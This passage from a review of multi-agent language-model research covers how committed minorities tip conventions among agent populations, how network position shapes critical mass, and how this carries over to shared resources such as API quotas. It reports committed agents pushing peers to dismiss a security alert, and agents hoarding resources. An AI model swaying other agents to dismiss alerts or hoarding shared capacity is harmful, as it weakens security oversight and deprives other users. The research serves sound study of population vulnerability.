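An operator might want to know how vulnerable a population is without introducing committed agents. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) tried to forecast the effect of such agents from logs of normal operation. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B reviewed the same security alert and decided, in repeated paired encounters, whether to escalate or dismiss it. As in the letter game, they scored points for matching. The evidence in the main scenario was borderline, and without committed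 agents, the population dismissed the alert about 53% of the time.

From 12 runs without committed agents, the researchers calculated how often an agent dismissed the alert after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of its last five partners had done so. Now suppose k of the 12 agents always dismiss it and the others do so at a rate m. The chance that a partner dismisses it is then roughly

(k + (12 − k)m)/12.

This gives the probability of each possible count in an agent's memory. The forecast is the value of m at which the agents' average response to those counts equals m.

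| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissal rate among the others | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The forecasts were off by an average of 0.6 percentage points, but the measured rates covered a narrow range. A guess of 65% for all three rates would have been off by about 3 points and still met the researchers' 5-point target. In later tests with up to 48 agents, the forecasts also stayed within 5 points but were usually slightly too high.

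Magistrali and Shani's fitted curve has a slope of about 0.47 at the normal dismissal rate, so the other agents amplify a committed group's effect, but there is no critical mass. Even when half of the population was committed, the others dismissed the alert only 69% of the time. Even after 30 rounds of pressure, the average dismissal rate returned close to its earlier level once the researchers replaced the committed agents with new ordinary ones. The conclusion that there is no critical mass is not quite certain, because the estimated upper limit on the slope is 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 1.02.

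The letter game had the same rewards for matching but often had a critical mass. The difference may be that agents in the alert task had evidence to consider. When an explicit rule forbade dismissing the alert, six committed agents who gave no reasons left the others' dismissal rate at about 1%. When the six argued their case, the rate rose to about 5%. Rewards alone therefore do not determine whether a population can tip. However, this experiment covers only one small model, and the other models that Magistrali and Shani considered barely varied their answers enough for a forecast.

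### Does it matter who interacts with whom?

In most of these experiments, any agent can meet any other. Two papers from October 2026 study agents that interact only with their neighbours in a network, and the papers' titles suggest opposite conclusions.

Passaro and colleagues ran the matching game with up to 100,000 simulated agents. They used four models' measured responses to every possible memory instead of calling a language model for each choice. The table shows the median critical mass for replacing a population's preferred word when committed agents are at random positions.

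| Model | Any agent can meet any other | Each agent has four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% |

The network lowered the critical mass substantially for Phi-4 but raised it for Llama. The position of the committed agents had a more consistent effect. On a network where a few agents had many connections, the median critical mass across all models was 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were the least connected.

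Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied confidence in factual claims. A model received a prior estimate of how likely a claim was to be true (for example, that people use only 10% of their brains), then saw another participant's estimate and revised its own. Dhayalkar used the measured revisions of eight models to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds on 27 networks. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average estimate.

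Some simulations included stubborn agents whose confidence in a claim stayed at 95%. Raising their share from zero to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it often prevented consensus. Populations of Qwen2.5 3B reached consensus in 90.7% of runs without stubborn agents and in 16.7% with them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 100% to zero.

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
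|---|---|---|
| What agents choose | One of two words | A level of confidence |
| Reward for matching | Yes | No |
| Models | Four, from Phi-4 to GPT-4o | Eight, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| Share of committed agents | Whatever it takes to change the convention | At most 10% |
| Position of committed agents | Varied | Not varied |
| Main measures | Winning word, speed, critical mass | Final average, spread of opinions |

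The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Passaro and colleagues also found that the network rarely affects the outcome when nobody is committed. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair where every run reached agreement, the word that usually won was the same on every network. The network mainly changed how long agreement took, by a factor of up to 12.

In the classical theory of consensus, agents repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, and connectivity also determines how fast they converge. In the theory's standard form, the population's average never changes, so connectivity would not explain the final average there either. Dhayalkar shows that language models break other assumptions of the theory; for instance, they sometimes move away from a partner's opinion. But the weak link between connectivity and the final average does not show that networks are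 unimportant.

The results for committed agents are also compatible. In the table for the matching game, every critical mass is above 10%, so a randomly placed committed minority of 10% would not usually have replaced the preferred word either. It could often have replaced the less popular word, for which the median was below 10% in several cases. Dhayalkar did not look for a critical mass or compare positions, so that paper does not contradict Passaro and colleagues' main findings about vulnerability.

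Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks, since agents can compromise between two levels of confidence but not between two words. The models' confidence in Dhayalkar's simulations also tended to drift up or down regardless of what their partners said, and downward drift worked against the stubborn agents. Even so, the other agents sometimes responded to them. Stubborn agents making up ten per cent of the population can raise the average by at most 0.095 through their own confidence alone, so where the shift was close to 0.15, other agents must have moved as well.

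The fall in consensus may partly reflect how Dhayalkar measured it. A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of confidence was below 0.12. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, and 10% of agents are fixed at 0.95, a run would count as fragmented even if all the other agents agreed exactly on a value below 0.55.

Simpler simulations without language models also provide evidence that network structure matters. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that both the network and agents' movement affect how conventions tip. An operator who wants to know how easily a minority could change a population should therefore test the minority at different positions in the network, even if the network makes no difference in normal operation.

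### From conventions to shared resources

Matching games reward agents for doing what others do, while most shared-resource games reward the opposite. Reversing the response curve with β = 2 makes agents avoid the busier of two identical servers as strongly as they previously followed the majority. If 16% of agents are then committed to one server, its share of users rises only from 50% to 53%, because other users move away. In the matching game, the same 16% brought almost everyone over. A critical mass measured in matching games therefore does not apply to this kind of resource.

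In a matching game, committed agents lose points only until the others join them. Once everyone matches, nobody gains by going back. On a commons, a player who holds back would still earn more by taking more, however many others hold back too. So even if a minority persuades everyone to hold back, the restraint may not last.

Critical masses could still matter for some shared resources:

- **Hoarding:** when agents reserve API calls because others are doing so, a slightly larger group of hoarders can set off a rush, as in the earlier example.
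- **A norm of restraint:** if agents hold back as long as most others do, a committed group could establish or destroy the norm.
- **Rules for sharing:** if agents can book a processor on either of two lists, a booking is useful only if the others check the same list. Choosing a list is a matching game, even though the processor is scarce.

A norm of restraint may be the hardest of these to establish among very many agents, because they usually see only the total. Yao and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents may need to see who is holding back before they hold back themselves.

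The convention experiments described here test none of these cases because they don't include a scarce resource. Among the resource experiments in the previous section, Piatti and colleagues' test with a greedy newcomer comes closest, but they did not vary the number of newcomers to look for a threshold. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) studies a committed minority that promotes climate action, which is closer to a norm of restraint, but it uses a mathematical model rather than an experiment.

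To study hoarding with Magistrali and Shani's method, an operator could show agents how many of five other users had recently reserved extra API calls, then record how often the agents did the same. How steeply that rate rises or falls with the number shown would show whether agents amplify or offset a minority of hoarders, and whether a critical mass is possible.

The operator should vary these reports at random instead of relying only on ordinary logs. Many agents may reserve extra calls at the same time because the quota is running low, which would look like copying in the logs. The operator could keep the reports true by choosing at random which five users each agent sees.
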